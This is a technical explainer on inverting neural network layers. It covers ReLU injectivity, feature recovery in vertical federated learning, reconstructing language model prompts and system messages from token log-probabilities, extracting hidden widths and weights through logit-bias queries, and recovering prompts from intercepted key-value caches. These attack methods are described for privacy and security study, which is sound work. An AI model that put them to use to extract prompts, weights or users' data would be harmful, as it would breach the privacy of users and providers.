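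In the running example, the input (1, −3, 1) gives Wx = (2, −2), which the ReLU turns into (2, 0). The attacker learns that x₁ + x₃ = 2 and x₂ + x₃ ≤ 0. The possible inputs fill half a plane, rather than the line they would form without the ReLU.

Ignoring the zeros discards information. The pseudoinverse of the first row alone returns (1, 0, 1), but that input would have produced (2, 1), not (2, 0). Lei and colleagues instead use linear programming, a standard method for finding a point that satisfies a list of linear equations and inequalities. This always finds an input that fits, but many others may fit too.

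The output of a ReLU layer can determine some inputs but not others, unlike that of a linear layer. The tall matrix [1 0; 0 1; 1 1] maps (2, 3) to (2, 3, 5), which the ReLU leaves unchanged, so the input is recoverable. But the layer maps both (−1, −1) and (−5, −2) to (0, 0, 0). If no entry of Wx is zero, the output determines x if and only if the active rows of W, those with positive outputs, have rank n.

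### Why an injective ReLU layer needs twice as many outputs

Puthawala, Kothari and colleagues (2020), in *Globally Injective ReLU Networks*, proved that a ReLU layer with n inputs and fewer than 2n outputs can't be injective on all inputs. Take an input x for which no entry of Wx is zero. Any row of W that gives a positive number for x gives a negative one for −x, so each row is active for only one of the two. Determining x from the output takes at least n active rows, and determining −x takes at least n others, so the layer needs at least 2n outputs.

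Stacking the identity matrix on its negative, W = [I; −I], achieves this minimum. For x = (3, −2), Wx is (3, −2, −3, 2), and the ReLU turns it into (3, 0, 0, 2). Subtracting the second half from the first gives (3, 0) − (0, 2) = (3, −2). The ReLU sets two of the four numbers to zero, but the negative of each remains in the other half.

Puthawala and colleagues showed that a layer with exactly 2n outputs is injective only if it has this pairing, with n independent rows and a negative multiple of each. Several layers of DCGAN, an image generator, have two outputs per input but lack the pairs, so they aren't injective. When they rebuilt the generator with paired filters, Puthawala and colleagues found that its images were of comparable quality.

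Biases can relax the requirement when the inputs are bounded, as pixel values are in practice. If every entry of Wx lies between −5 and 5, adding a bias of 5 to each entry keeps every row active, so the ReLU leaves every entry unchanged. More generally, *Convex Geometry of ReLU-layers, Injectivity on the Ball and Local Reconstruction* (2023) shows that larger biases keep more rows active and so favour injectivity. *Injectivity of ReLU-layers* (2024) gives algorithms that estimate how far the biases can shift before a layer stops being injective on a given set of inputs.

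Later layers of a deep network can't recover information that an earlier layer lost. *Deep ReLU networks* (2024) therefore notes that a network is injective only if its first layer is, its first two layers together are, and so on. The width doesn't have to double at every layer, which over ten layers would make the last one 1,024 times as wide as the input. Puthawala and colleagues proved that, with probability one, a random matrix can shrink the output of an injective ReLU layer to 2n + 1 numbers without making any two inputs collide. The matrix is wide, so it has a null space, but no two different outputs of the earlier layer differ by a vector in that null space.

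### How many outputs do random weights need?

A random layer has no paired rows, so it needs more outputs to be injective. A typical input activates about half the rows, but injectivity requires at least n active rows for every input, including the one that activates the fewest for the given weights.

Puthawala and colleagues proved that large ReLU layers with independent normally distributed weights and no biases are almost never injective with up to 3.3 outputs per input and almost always injective with 10.5 or more. Later work lowered the upper figure to 9.091, and one conjecture put the exact threshold at about 8.34. *Injectivity of ReLU networks* (Maillard, Bandeira and colleagues, 2023) refuted that conjecture and used methods from statistical physics to predict a threshold of about 6.7. *The injectivity threshold of a Gaussian ReLU layer* (Xie, 2026) proved that the formula behind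 this prediction is correct and that the threshold is at least 4 and below 7. Its numerical estimate is 6.698.

An attacker usually wants to recover one particular input, which takes far fewer outputs than making every input recoverable. Lei and colleagues proved that 2.1 outputs per input dimension are enough to recover a given input with high probability. Puthawala and colleagues tested this ratio with handwritten digits. They could recover ordinary digits, but not an input they had constructed to point away from most of the weight matrix's rows. They also couldn't recover blends of a digit and the constructed input that were too close to the constructed input.

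Recovery at this ratio is also sensitive to noise, because only the active rows help. By the Marchenko–Pastur law, a large random matrix with 2.1 rows per column has a condition number of about 5.5. Only about half of those rows are active, which leaves about 1.05 per column and raises the condition number to about 82. The condition number of the full matrix therefore greatly understates how sensitive recovery from a ReLU layer is to noise.

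### The positions of the zeros can reveal the input

Together, the inequalities that replace the lost equations can reveal a lot. In *A Privacy Study of Sparse Collaborative Inference*, Hoefler, Mueller and Samek (2026) took the output of a ReLU partway through an image classifier and kept only the largest 5% of its values. They then trained decoders to reconstruct the image from the positions of those values, the values themselves, or both. The table gives the similarity to the original photograph on a scale where identical images score 1.

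| What the decoder received | Similarity |
|---|---|
| Positions and values | 0.435 |
| Positions only | 0.428 |
| Values at random positions | 0.145 |
| Random positions only | 0.142 |

For faces, reconstructions from positions alone were matched to the right person among 211 candidates 20.8% of the time, compared with 0.47% by chance, even though none of those people were in the decoder's training data.

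The decoders needed knowledge of what images look like. An attack that only searched for an image with matching positions scored 0.059 on the photographs. These positions mark the largest values rather than all the positive ones, but either kind of position shows only whether a number passed a threshold. A defence that hides the sizes of the outputs but not which ones are zero could therefore leave much of the image exposed.

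### What normalisation discards

Normalisation rescales a vector to keep its entries in a convenient range. LayerNorm subtracts the average of the entries and divides by their standard deviation, so (1, 2, 3), (11, 12, 13) and (10, 20, 30) all become (−1.22, 0, 1.22). It then applies learned scales and shifts, which an attacker with the weights can undo if no scale is zero.

Gupta, Ozdemir and Anumanchipalli (2024), in *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm*, describe this geometrically. LayerNorm removes the part of the vector that points along (1, 1, …, 1) and then sets the length of the rest to a fixed value. The attacker therefore loses only two numbers, the mean and the length, however long the vector is. (Implementations usually add a tiny constant before dividing, so the output still depends very slightly on the original length, but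 rounding tends to hide this.)

*Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced RMSNorm, a simpler version of layer normalisation that doesn't subtract the mean and discards only the vector's length. It gives (1, 2, 3) and (10, 20, 30) the same output, but gives (11, 12, 13) a different one. Puthawala and colleagues point out that batch normalisation discards nothing when a trained model runs, because it uses fixed averages from training.

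For language models, the lost mean hardly matters. Gupta and colleagues ran a million tokens of Wikipedia text through seven models and found that hidden states had, on average, almost no component along (1, 1, …, 1). Their lengths varied widely, so an attacker who inverts a normalised vector can recover the original direction almost exactly and still have a large squared error.

### Inverting a network layer by layer

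To invert a whole network, an attacker can start at the output and work backwards. At each layer they undo the nonlinear step, subtract the bias and apply the pseudoinverse. This is exact if every nonlinear step is one-to-one and every matrix has full column rank. Otherwise, errors in the recovered input of one layer affect the recovery of all earlier layers.

Suppose a sigmoid produces the hidden vector (0.9, 0.2, 0.5), and the matrix in the running example maps it to (1.4, 0.7). The pseudoinverse returns (0.7, 0, 0.7), but a sigmoid never outputs exactly 0, so no input could have produced this vector and the attack stops. Adding a small multiple of the null vector gives (0.8, 0.1, 0.6). The matrix also maps this vector to (1.4, 0.7), and the sigmoid could have produced it. Undoing the sigmoid gives (1.39, −2.20, 0.41), while the true values were (2.20, −1.39, 0). The attacker then carries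 this error back to the previous layer with no sign that anything is wrong.

When several linear layers are consecutive, the attacker can avoid such problems by multiplying their matrices first. The attacker cannot do this when a nonlinear step separates the layers, and the combined map has no standard pseudoinverse. *Déjà-VAE* (2026) explains that the first two Penrose conditions carry over to nonlinear maps, but the two symmetry conditions, which single out the shortest solution, do not. According to *Pseudo-Invertible Neural Networks* (2026), many different inverses are then equally valid.

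Noise also compounds across layers. For random ReLU layers with at least five outputs per input, Lei and colleagues show that the largest error in the recovered input is at most (2/c)ᵈ times the largest error in the output, where d is the number of layers and c is a constant of at most 2 that depends on the weights. If c = 1, this bound doubles with every layer and reaches 64 times the output error after six layers. This is the worst case, and actual errors may be much smaller.

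For arbitrary weights, even finding an input that produces a given output can be hard. Lei and colleagues proved that deciding whether such an input exists is NP-complete for four-layer ReLU networks, so no known method solves every case in a reasonable time.

#### Two tests from 2026

Pattichis and colleagues inverted digit classifiers using a pseudoinverse and a random null-space vector at each linear layer. The activation between these layers was SELU, which is one-to-one but never goes below about −1.76. Their method starts from the target class probabilities and undoes the softmax, up to an unknown constant. If undoing a SELU gives an infinite value, the method stops with an error. Otherwise, it runs the finished image through the network to check the result.

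The networks with one, two and six layers classified 91.5%, 95.4% and 96.9% of real digits correctly, but they also accepted the method's images. There was no original image to recover, so the test shows only that the method can find inputs that fit a given output. The method doesn't handle ReLU, but Pattichis and colleagues plan to use linear programming for that.

In *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference*, Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues (2026) want customers to be able to inspect a few of a model's intermediate values to check that a cloud provider ran the promised model. A dishonest provider might try to forge those values by working backwards from an output. To test this, Anchuri and colleagues inverted a small ReLU network that takes four measurements of an iris flower, passes them through layers of 64 and 32 numbers, and outputs a score for each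 of three species. The table shows how many of 120 samples they reconstructed to within a given tolerance using the pseudoinverse.

| Tolerance | 64-number layer | 32-number layer | Output layer | All layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 0.8% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.001 | 9.2% | 1.7% | 100% | 0% |
| 0.01 | 60.8% | 17.5% | 100% | 11.7% |
| 0.1 | 100% | 73.3% | 100% | 73.3% |

Ridge regularisation did about equally well, with 12.5% compared with 11.7% at a tolerance of 0.01. The perfect score at the output layer was guaranteed, because the pseudoinverse of a wide matrix with full rank always fits the output exactly.

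Anchuri and colleagues blame the failure largely on ReLU and say that the attack succeeded with sigmoid layers, but they give no figures for the sigmoid version. The network's shape is at least as serious an obstacle, and changing the activation function doesn't remove it. Two of the three matrices are wide, and the attacker has to infer 32 numbers from three in the first step. Any continuous function that turns four numbers into three gives some different inputs the same output, so even the sigmoid attack can't recover every possible flower's measurements exactly. At best, it always finds measurements that produce the right scores, but these may belong to a different flower.

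## What do a classifier's scores or a language model's token probabilities reveal?

Classifiers and language models usually report probabilities, which the softmax function computes from the logits of the final linear layer. Softmax is nonlinear, but it discards only one number, regardless of how many classes or tokens there are. An attacker with the weights can therefore undo it almost completely, and how much of the layer's input they recover depends mainly on how many probabilities they see. For example, a credit model with three classes gives two equations per customer, while a language model can give more than 100,000 for each token it writes.

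### Why softmax hides only one number

Softmax turns the logits z₁, z₂, … into the probabilities

pₖ = exp(zₖ) / S

where S is the sum of exp(z) over all the classes. Taking logarithms gives ln pₖ = zₖ − ln S. The term ln S is the same for every class, so it cancels when the attacker subtracts one log-probability from another:

ln pⱼ − ln pₖ = zⱼ − zₖ

The probabilities determine every difference between logits but not their overall level, since adding the same number to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The c − 1 differences between consecutive logits determine all the others, so c probabilities give c − 1 linear equations in the layer's input.

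If the running example's output (4, 2) is a pair of logits, the probabilities are 0.881 and 0.119. The logarithm of their ratio is 2, so the attacker learns that x₁ − x₂ = 2 but can no longer determine x₁ + x₃ or x₂ + x₃.

In matrix terms, the attacker subtracts each row of W from the row above it. The results from earlier sections apply to this difference matrix, which has one fewer row than W. For the large Vision Transformer with 1,000 classes, that leaves 999 equations for 1,024 unknowns. With ten classes, it leaves nine equations, and the pseudoinverse would recover less than 1% of the squared length of an input with no preferred direction.

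### The equality solving attack

A few equations can be enough when the attacker already knows most of the input. This is the position of the bank that shares a credit model with a financial technology firm. Luo and colleagues assume that the model is a logistic regression, which is a single linear layer followed by a softmax (or a sigmoid if there are only two classes). Their example has three classes and these weights:

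| Class | Age | Income | Deposit | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.0002 | 0.0005 | 0.09 |
| 2 | 0.06 | 0.0005 | 0.0002 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | 0.05 |

The bank knows that a customer is 25 and has an income of 2,000, but not that their deposit is 8,000 or that their average number of online purchases is 3. The model returns the probabilities 0.867, 0.084 and 0.049.

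The bank first computes the differences between the logits, ln(0.867/0.084) = 2.334 and ln(0.084/0.049) = 0.539. It then subtracts neighbouring rows of the weight table, which gives (0.02, −0.0003, 0.0003, 0.01) and (0.05, 0.0004, −0.0002, 0.03).

The customer's age and income contribute 25 · 0.02 − 2,000 · 0.0003 = −0.1 to the first difference and 25 · 0.05 + 2,000 · 0.0004 = 2.05 to the second. Subtracting these contributions leaves two equations for the deposit d and the shopping figure s:

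0.0003d + 0.01s = 2.434

−0.0002d + 0.03s = −1.511

Subtracting the second equation from three times the first gives 0.0011d = 8.813, so d = 8,011.8. Substituting this into the first equation gives s = 3.045 (Luo and colleagues print 3.046). The small errors come from rounding, and with exact probabilities the bank would get 8,000 and 3.

To run the attack, the bank needs the weights for the firm's features as well as its own, and it may not have the firm's. *Vertical Federated Learning* (Liu, Kang and colleagues, 2022) surveys such joint models, including one that the Chinese bank WeBank built with an invoice agency to assess the financial risk of business customers. According to the survey, each company usually keeps its own part of the model, unlike in Luo and colleagues' example.

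### When is the recovery exact?

Luo and colleagues state that the bank recovers the unknown features exactly if there are at most c − 1 of them. But the columns of the difference matrix for those features must also be independent. If online shopping had the weight 0.09 in all three classes, it would raise every logit equally and cancel out of both equations, so the bank could not recover it, even with two equations for two unknowns. Rassouli, Varasteh and Gündüz (2022), in *Privacy Against Inference Attacks in Vertical Federated Learning*, note that in many practical cases the matrix has the highest rank its shape allows.

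Luo and colleagues tested the attack on four public datasets, with all features scaled to between 0 and 1. They hid between 10% and 60% of the features from the attacker.

| Dataset | Features | Classes | Most unknown features that can be recovered exactly | Mean squared error from always guessing zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 20 | 2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| Credit card | 23 | 2 | 1 | 0.07 |
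| Drive diagnosis | 48 | 11 | 10 | 0.225 |
| News popularity | 59 | 5 | 4 | 0.17 |

The error was zero whenever the number of unknown features was within the limit. On the drive diagnosis data, for example, the attacker recovered 10 unknown features perfectly from 11 class probabilities. Beyond the limit, the attack returned the shortest input that fits, and the error grew with the number of unknown features, fastest on the bank marketing data.

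The last column of the table helps explain why. It is half of an upper bound that Luo and colleagues derive for the attack's error. Their bound is twice as high as it needs to be because the shortest estimate is perpendicular to its own error, so the squared error can't exceed the squared length of the true input. Guessing zero for every feature would give a squared error equal to that squared length.

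Luo and colleagues point out that, even beyond the limit, the attack did far better than random guessing on the credit card and drive diagnosis data. For the credit card data, this is weak evidence of a leak. A guess drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 has an expected squared error of at least 1/12, or about 0.083, for any true value, while always guessing zero, without using the scores, would give an error of only 0.07.

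### Better estimates than the shortest one

A sensible guess for a feature between 0 and 1, made without the scores or the weights, is one half. Rassouli and colleagues show that its expected squared error is always 1/12 lower than that of a guess drawn uniformly at random from that range. They also ran the pseudoinverse attack on four datasets. On three of them, guessing one half for every feature beat the attack in most of the cases where exact recovery was impossible.

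The attacker can do better by combining the guess with the equations. Let W be the difference matrix for the unknown features and y the right-hand sides of the equations. The input closest to the midpoint among all those that fit is

x̂ = W⁺y + ½(I − W⁺W)𝟏

where 𝟏 is a vector of ones. This is the estimate from the mean and the pseudoinverse in an earlier section, with one half standing in for the unknown mean.

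Suppose a three-class model gives the equations of the running example, and the true features are (0.9, 0.4, 0.5). Then y = (1.4, 0.9).

| Method | Estimate | Squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Pseudoinverse | (0.63, 0.13, 0.77) | 0.21 |
| Guess one half | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5) | 0.17 |
| Closest fit to the midpoint | (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.03 |

Unlike the pseudoinverse, the closest fit is never less accurate than the midpoint, because it removes all of the row-space part of the midpoint's error and leaves the null-space part unchanged.

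The attacker can also use the range of the features. If the true features are (1, 0, 0), then y = (1, 0), and the pseudoinverse returns (0.67, −0.33, 0.33). But features can't be negative, so x₂ + x₃ = 0 means that both are zero, and x₁ must then be 1. The attacker recovers the input exactly, even though the matrix has a null space.

Rassouli and colleagues look for the centre of the smallest ball containing every input that fits the equations and lies within the allowed range. This point, the Chebyshev centre, has the lowest worst-case error. It is hard to compute when there are many features, so they use two approximations. One is the allowed input closest to the midpoint of the range, which they prove is at least as accurate as the closest solution found without enforcing the range. The other performed about equally well in their tests. Even the simplest correction, replacing negative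 values with 0 and values above 1 with 1, improved on the plain pseudoinverse.

The firm can calculate in advance how well an attacker could recover inputs with the pseudoinverse, because the expected error depends only on the firm's own data and weights.

Observing more customers doesn't improve any of these methods, because each customer brings new unknowns as well as new equations. It does help another attack, in which Luo and colleagues train a neural network to fill in the unknown features from the bank's own features, adjusting it until the joint model gives the filled-in records the same scores as the real ones. The network can learn how the two firms' features vary together, and the method also works when the joint model is a neural network.

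With 40% of the bank marketing features hidden, this attack had an error of 0.12 on a logistic regression, compared with 0.25 for random guessing. Always guessing one half would, by the arithmetic above, have given an error between 0.16 and 0.18, depending on which of two distributions the random guesses were drawn from. So the attack recovered some information about the hidden features, but less than the comparison with random guessing suggests.

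### Rounding the scores

One countermeasure is to report fewer decimal places. The attack takes logarithms of the probabilities, so it is sensitive to the relative error in each one, and rounding causes the largest relative errors in small probabilities. Rounding to three decimals can change 0.049 by about 1%, but 0.867 by only about 0.06%. The table repeats the bank's calculation with different rounding.

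| Decimals | Probabilities | Deposit | Online shopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| No rounding | exact | 8,000 | 3 |
| 3 | 0.867, 0.084, 0.049 | 8,012 | 3.05 |
| 2 | 0.87, 0.08, 0.05 | 8,218 | 2.12 |
| 1 | 0.9, 0.1, 0.0 | no result | no result |

If the probabilities are reported to one decimal, the third becomes zero, which has no logarithm. The bank could still use the first two probabilities, but they give only one equation for two unknowns.

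Luo and colleagues found the same pattern on two of their datasets. Rounding the scores to three digits had little effect on the equality solving attack, while rounding to one digit made it worse than random guessing. But their neural network attack did about as well with one-digit scores as with exact ones, because it relies on correlations across many customers instead of precise equations.

### From token probabilities to the hidden state

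An attacker with the weights and all the logits can compute a language model's final hidden state, the vector that enters its last layer. The full set of token probabilities is almost always enough too. Probabilities determine the logits only up to a constant added to all of them, which for Llama 3 8B still leaves 128,255 equations for 4,096 unknowns. The missing constant would matter only if moving the hidden state in some direction raised all 128,256 logits equally, which is very unlikely.

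*Better Language Model Inversion by Compactly Representing Next-Token Distributions* (Nazir, Finlayson and colleagues, 2025) shows that an attacker needs only D + 1 of a language model's log-probabilities to capture the information in its hidden state, where D is the width of that state. Subtracting one of these log-probabilities from the other D gives D numbers equal to Ah, where h is the hidden state and A is a square matrix of differences between the tokens' weights. If A is invertible, these numbers contain all the information in h. An attacker who doesn't know the weights can't calculate h from Ah, but does know h up to multiplication by an invertible matrix.

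For example, a tiny model might have the hidden state (h₁, h₂) = (2, 1) and four tokens with weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (1, 1) and (0, 0). The logits are 2, 1, 3 and 0, and the probabilities are 0.237, 0.087, 0.644 and 0.032. Subtracting the fourth token's log-probability from those of the first and third gives 2 and 3. An attacker with the weights can solve h₁ = 2 and h₁ + h₂ = 3 to get (2, 1). An attacker without the weights has only the pair (2, 3), but no other hidden state would have produced it.

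The method fails if the attacker picks tokens whose weights are too similar, because A is then singular or close to it. Nazir and colleagues got better results with D + 100 randomly chosen tokens than with the first D in the vocabulary, probably because some of those first tokens have almost linearly dependent weights. The extra 100 tokens would help even without this problem, because a random square matrix of width 4,096 typically has a condition number of about 19,000, and adding 100 rows lowers it to about 170.

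Rounding is a much bigger obstacle with a language model than with the bank. Probabilities add up to 1, so at most 2,000 tokens can have a probability of 0.0005 or more. If a service rounded probabilities to three decimals, every other token's would round to zero, and the attacker would have fewer than 2,000 equations for Llama 3's 4,096 unknowns. Services that report log-probabilities avoid this problem, because a rounded logarithm such as −14.32 gives a very unlikely token's probability with the same relative precision as a likely one's.

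### From hidden states to the prompt

An attacker usually wants the text given to the model rather than the hidden state. Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Language Model Inversion*, first showed that the probabilities for a single next token can reveal that text. They replaced one word in a Wikipedia passage with a synonym and compared the model's predictions for the two versions. Far from the replaced word, the most likely next tokens barely changed, but the probabilities of unlikely tokens still differed in their exact digits.

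Morris and colleagues then trained a second language model, T5, to reconstruct the prompt from the log-probabilities of all 32,000 tokens in Llama 2's vocabulary. Their method, L2T, recovered 27% of unseen prompts exactly from the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2.

Nazir and colleagues' method, PILS ("prompt inversion from logprob sequences"), also uses T5 but gives it the compressed vectors. Because these are much smaller, the attacker can use the vectors from many consecutive tokens of the model's answer. T5 doesn't need to be given the matrix A, because its training vectors were transformed by the same matrix.

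The table shows the percentage of prompts that each method recovered exactly from the chat version of Llama 2. L2T++ is a version of L2T tuned for this model, and O2P uses only the text the model generates. The training data resembled the general instructions but not the other two sets.

| Method | What it uses | General instructions | Coding requests | Helpfulness and safety dialogues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
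| L2T | Probabilities, 1 token | 17.0% | 2.5% | 2.0% |
| L2T++ | Probabilities, 1 token | 23.4% | 8.2% | 6.6% |
| O2P | Text only | 21.1% | 16.9% | 1.2% |
| PILS | Compressed vector, 1 token | 24.3% | 3.2% | 1.5% |
| PILS | Compressed vectors, 64 tokens | 51.1% | 60.5% | 13.0% |

With one token, PILS did roughly as well as L2T despite using about 4,200 numbers instead of 32,000, which fits the theorem that the compression loses no information. When Morris and colleagues blanked out part of the probabilities, L2T performed poorly until they had restored almost all of them. The PILS result suggests that this was a limitation of L2T, since the probabilities of about 13% of the tokens already carry the same information as the full list.

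Most of the improvement comes from using more tokens. Chat models often paraphrase the request in their answers, so some words of the prompt become recoverable only after the model has generated several tokens. In one of Nazir and colleagues' examples, PILS recovered the word "afraid" from the prompt once the model had written "fear".

The one-token results also show where the difficulty lies. The linear algebra recovers the final hidden state essentially without loss, yet T5 turns it into the exact prompt only about a quarter of the time. (Attackers who know the model's weights can do much better from hidden states.)

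PILS was less effective in other settings. On Llama 3 Instruct, a version of PILS trained on 16 tokens and tested on 32 exactly recovered 32.6% of general instructions. Its predictions were also much less accurate for system messages, the hidden instructions that a company places before a user's text. The F1 score, which measures how many tokens the guess and the truth share, was 38 and 34 out of 100 on two collections of these messages, compared with 89 on general instructions.

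A trained inverter also doesn't transfer well to other models. When Nazir and colleagues applied one trained on Llama 2 to Mistral 7B, it scored an F1 of 38 on general instructions, compared with 61 for O2P. An attacker may not need probabilities for the original Llama 2, which has no chat training. The best of a set of handwritten requests to reveal the prompt recovered 61.5% of the coding prompts, while PILS recovered 48.1%.

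### What providers let outsiders see

Commercial services rarely publish every token's probability. Many have shown log-probabilities for only the few most likely tokens, and five of these give only four equations for the layer's input. But some services also let users add a number, called a logit bias, to any token's logit. Morris and colleagues showed how to use this to measure the probabilities a service doesn't show. If the most likely token has a log-probability of −0.5 and a bias above 6.2 makes another token overtake it, the other token's log-probability is −0.5 − 6.2 = −6.7. A binary search finds this threshold in a few queries.

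Compression greatly reduces the number of log-probabilities the attack needs. Nazir and colleagues estimate that PILS would need about 4,600 for each token of the answer to attack OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, while L2T would need all 100,277. PILS could therefore use 21 tokens and still need fewer log-probabilities than L2T would need for one.

Researchers had already used the same structure to learn about the models themselves. Logit vectors from any number of prompts span no more dimensions than the hidden state has, so an attacker can find the hidden state's width by collecting more vectors than the suspected width and looking for a sharp drop in their singular values. *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* used this method to find widths of 1,024 and 2,048 for OpenAI's ada and babbage models. For less than $20, the researchers also recovered the final weight matrix of both models,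 up to multiplication by an unknown invertible matrix. They also found the width of GPT-3.5 Turbo but withheld it at OpenAI's request.

OpenAI and Google then changed their interfaces to block the attack or make it more expensive. In 2025, Nazir and colleagues reported that some services had withdrawn the logit bias, which stops an attacker from measuring the logits of tokens they choose, while others still offered it. Hiding the log-probabilities but keeping the bias gives much weaker protection than withdrawing the bias. In the 2024 experiments, an attacker who saw only the top token could still measure each logit to about 18 bits of precision with an average of 3.7 queries.

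## Can a prompt be recovered from a language model's key-value cache?

A provider can limit what its public interface shows, but its machines still hold detailed representations of every prompt. The key-value cache is a particularly large one, with a key vector and a value vector for every token at every attention layer.

Llama 3.1 8B has 32 layers, each of which caches 1,024 key entries and 1,024 value entries per token. That makes 65,536 numbers per token, or 131,072 bytes in a 16-bit format, so the cache for a 100,000-token conversation takes up about 13 gigabytes. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports an average of 3.94 characters of English text per token, so the cache is roughly 33,000 times the size of the text.

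Providers often store the key-value cache, move it between devices and reuse it across requests. According to *When Shuffling Fails* (Yi, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), this can expose the cache to the infrastructure's operator and to other customers on the same system. The cache is usually unencrypted, and Luo, Shao and colleagues argue in *Shadow in the Cache* that standard encryption would be too slow for caches of tens or hundreds of gigabytes. They tested what an attacker with the public weights of the model, or of its base version, could learn from an intercepted cache.

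### Inverting the first layer

The first layer is the easiest to attack because its input depends on only one token. In the Llama models, the layer takes the token's embedding e, normalises it, and multiplies the result x = N(e) by a key matrix and a value matrix. It then rotates the key by an amount that depends on the token's position p:

k = RₚW_K x and v = W_V x

The rotation, called rotary position embedding, lets the model account for how far apart two tokens are. It groups the entries of the key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle θ proportional to p, using the matrix [cos θ −sin θ; sin θ cos θ]. Each pair has its own rate of rotation.

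To reverse this, the attacker first rotates each pair back. If the model turned the pair (4, 2) by 90 degrees, the cache contains (−2, 4), and turning it 90 degrees the other way gives (4, 2). The attacker can calculate the angles from the model's design and each entry's place in the cache. Rotation doesn't change lengths, so undoing it doesn't magnify errors. The model doesn't rotate values, so they don't need this step.

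The attacker then estimates x by multiplying the key by the inverse or pseudoinverse of W_K, or the value by that of W_V. They compare the estimate with the embedding of every token in the vocabulary, normalised in the same way, and choose the closest. This recovers the correct token even from an inexact estimate, as long as no other token is as close.

#### Square and wide key matrices

In standard multi-head attention, every head has its own keys and values. The original LLaMA 7B has 32 heads of 128 dimensions each, for a total of 4,096, which is also the model's width. Its key and value projection matrices are therefore square, and if they have full rank, either the keys or the values are enough to recover x exactly.

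Llama 3.1 8B uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share one set of keys and values, so its key and value matrices each have only 1,024 rows for 4,096 columns. An attacker can stack the two matrices because both act on the same input x, but this gives only 2,048 equations for 4,096 unknowns and leaves at least 2,048 dimensions of x undetermined. If x has no preferred direction, the pseudoinverse would recover half of its squared length on average, compared with a quarter from the keys alone.

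Stacking is also useful for LLaMA 7B, even though one of its matrices may be enough. For random matrices of this size, stacking two would reduce the typical condition number from about 19,000 to about 6.

The keys of later layers can't simply be added to the stack, because the model computes them from different hidden states.

#### An unexplained success

Luo, Shao and colleagues ran the attack on 1,000 samples from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots. The table gives the first-layer results as ROUGE-L scores, which measure how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. Identical texts score 1.

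| Model | Key entries per token | Width | Key entries ÷ width | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B | 4,096 | 4,096 | 100% | 1.00 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 512 | 2,048 | 25% | 0.99 |
| Llama 3.2 3B Instruct | 1,024 | 3,072 | 33% | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1,024 | 4,096 | 25% | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 512 | 3,584 | 14% | 0.19 |

The results for LLaMA 7B are what the algebra predicts. Surprisingly, the attack recovered almost everything from Llama 3.2 1B, even though the model's matrices are wide. The attack also scored 1.00 on two other datasets, one of instructions and one of mathematics problems, so the result wasn't specific to the first dataset.

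The published dimensions contradict Luo, Shao and colleagues' suggestion that the 1B model's projection matrix may have a particularly high rank relative to the model's width. PyTorch's *Source code for torchtune.models.llama3_2._model_builders* gives the 1B model a width of 2,048, 32 heads and 8 sets of keys and values. Each head has 64 numbers and a full key has 512, so the rank can be at most a quarter of the width. As a share of width, the limit is the same for the 8B model and higher for the 3B model, yet the attack failed on both.

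The Qwen result doesn't fit either. *Hallucinated Span Detection with Multi-View Attention Features* (2025) reports that the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 has 28 query heads but only 4 sets of keys and values, so its limit is one seventh of the width. That is the lowest limit in the table, but the model scored higher than the 3B and 8B Llama models.

The proposed explanation could be right only if the 3B and 8B matrices had ranks far below the maximum, which would be unusual for trained attention layers. Other obvious differences don't neatly separate the 1B model from the larger two. For example, PyTorch's versions of the 1B and 3B models each use a single matrix for both input embeddings and output scores by default, so this can't explain why the 1B model was easier to attack. For now, the 1B model's near-perfect score is unexplained.

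The failures are also puzzling, because an attacker can identify a token without recovering all of x. If the embeddings had no preferred directions, the estimate from the 8B model's keys would have a cosine similarity of about 0.5 with the correct token's embedding. The best match among 128,256 unrelated embeddings would reach only about 0.08, so the correct token should be easy to identify.

Real embeddings have preferred directions, which makes them harder to tell apart. The attacker's distance measure could also cause mistakes. Suppose the correct vector has length 1 and the estimate keeps a quarter of its squared length, so the squared distance between them is 0.75. An unrelated vector of length 0.5, perpendicular to the estimate, is closer, with a squared distance of 0.5. Either problem could contribute to the failures, but neither explains why the 1B model was different.

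### Looking up the token instead

Llama 3's vocabulary has only 128,256 tokens, so an attacker can pass each one through the layer and see which produces the observed output, without inverting the matrix. The matrix has a large null space, but this makes two tokens indistinguishable only if the difference between their vectors lies in it.

Suppose the running example W = [1 0 1; 0 1 1] is a key matrix and the vocabulary has four tokens with vectors (3, 1, 1), (1, 2, 3), (0, 0, 5) and (2, 2, 0). The attacker observes y = (5, 5). The pseudoinverse returns (1.67, 1.67, 3.33), and the table compares the two ways of choosing a token.

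| Candidate | Distance from the pseudoinverse estimate | Output | Distance from (5, 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 1, 1) | 2.77 | (4, 2) | 3.16 |
| (1, 2, 3) | 0.82 | (4, 5) | 1 |
| (0, 0, 5) | 2.89 | (5, 5) | 0 |
| (2, 2, 0) | 3.37 | (2, 2) | 4.24 |

The candidate closest to the estimate is (1, 2, 3), which is wrong because it would have produced (4, 5). Comparing outputs identifies (0, 0, 5). The estimate lacks the null-space part of the true vector, so measuring its distance from complete candidates counts that missing part as an error. Comparing outputs avoids this error because it ignores the null-space part of every candidate. An attacker using the pseudoinverse can get the same match by first projecting each candidate onto the row space.

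Real models have much larger vocabularies, but their keys are also much larger. Llama 3's 128,256 tokens form about 8.2 billion pairs. If the differences between their vectors had no preferred direction, the 8B model's key matrix would keep about 25% of the squared distance between a typical pair and roughly 19% for the worst pair. Specifying one token takes only 17 bits, while a key of 1,024 numbers in a 16-bit format occupies 16,384 bits.

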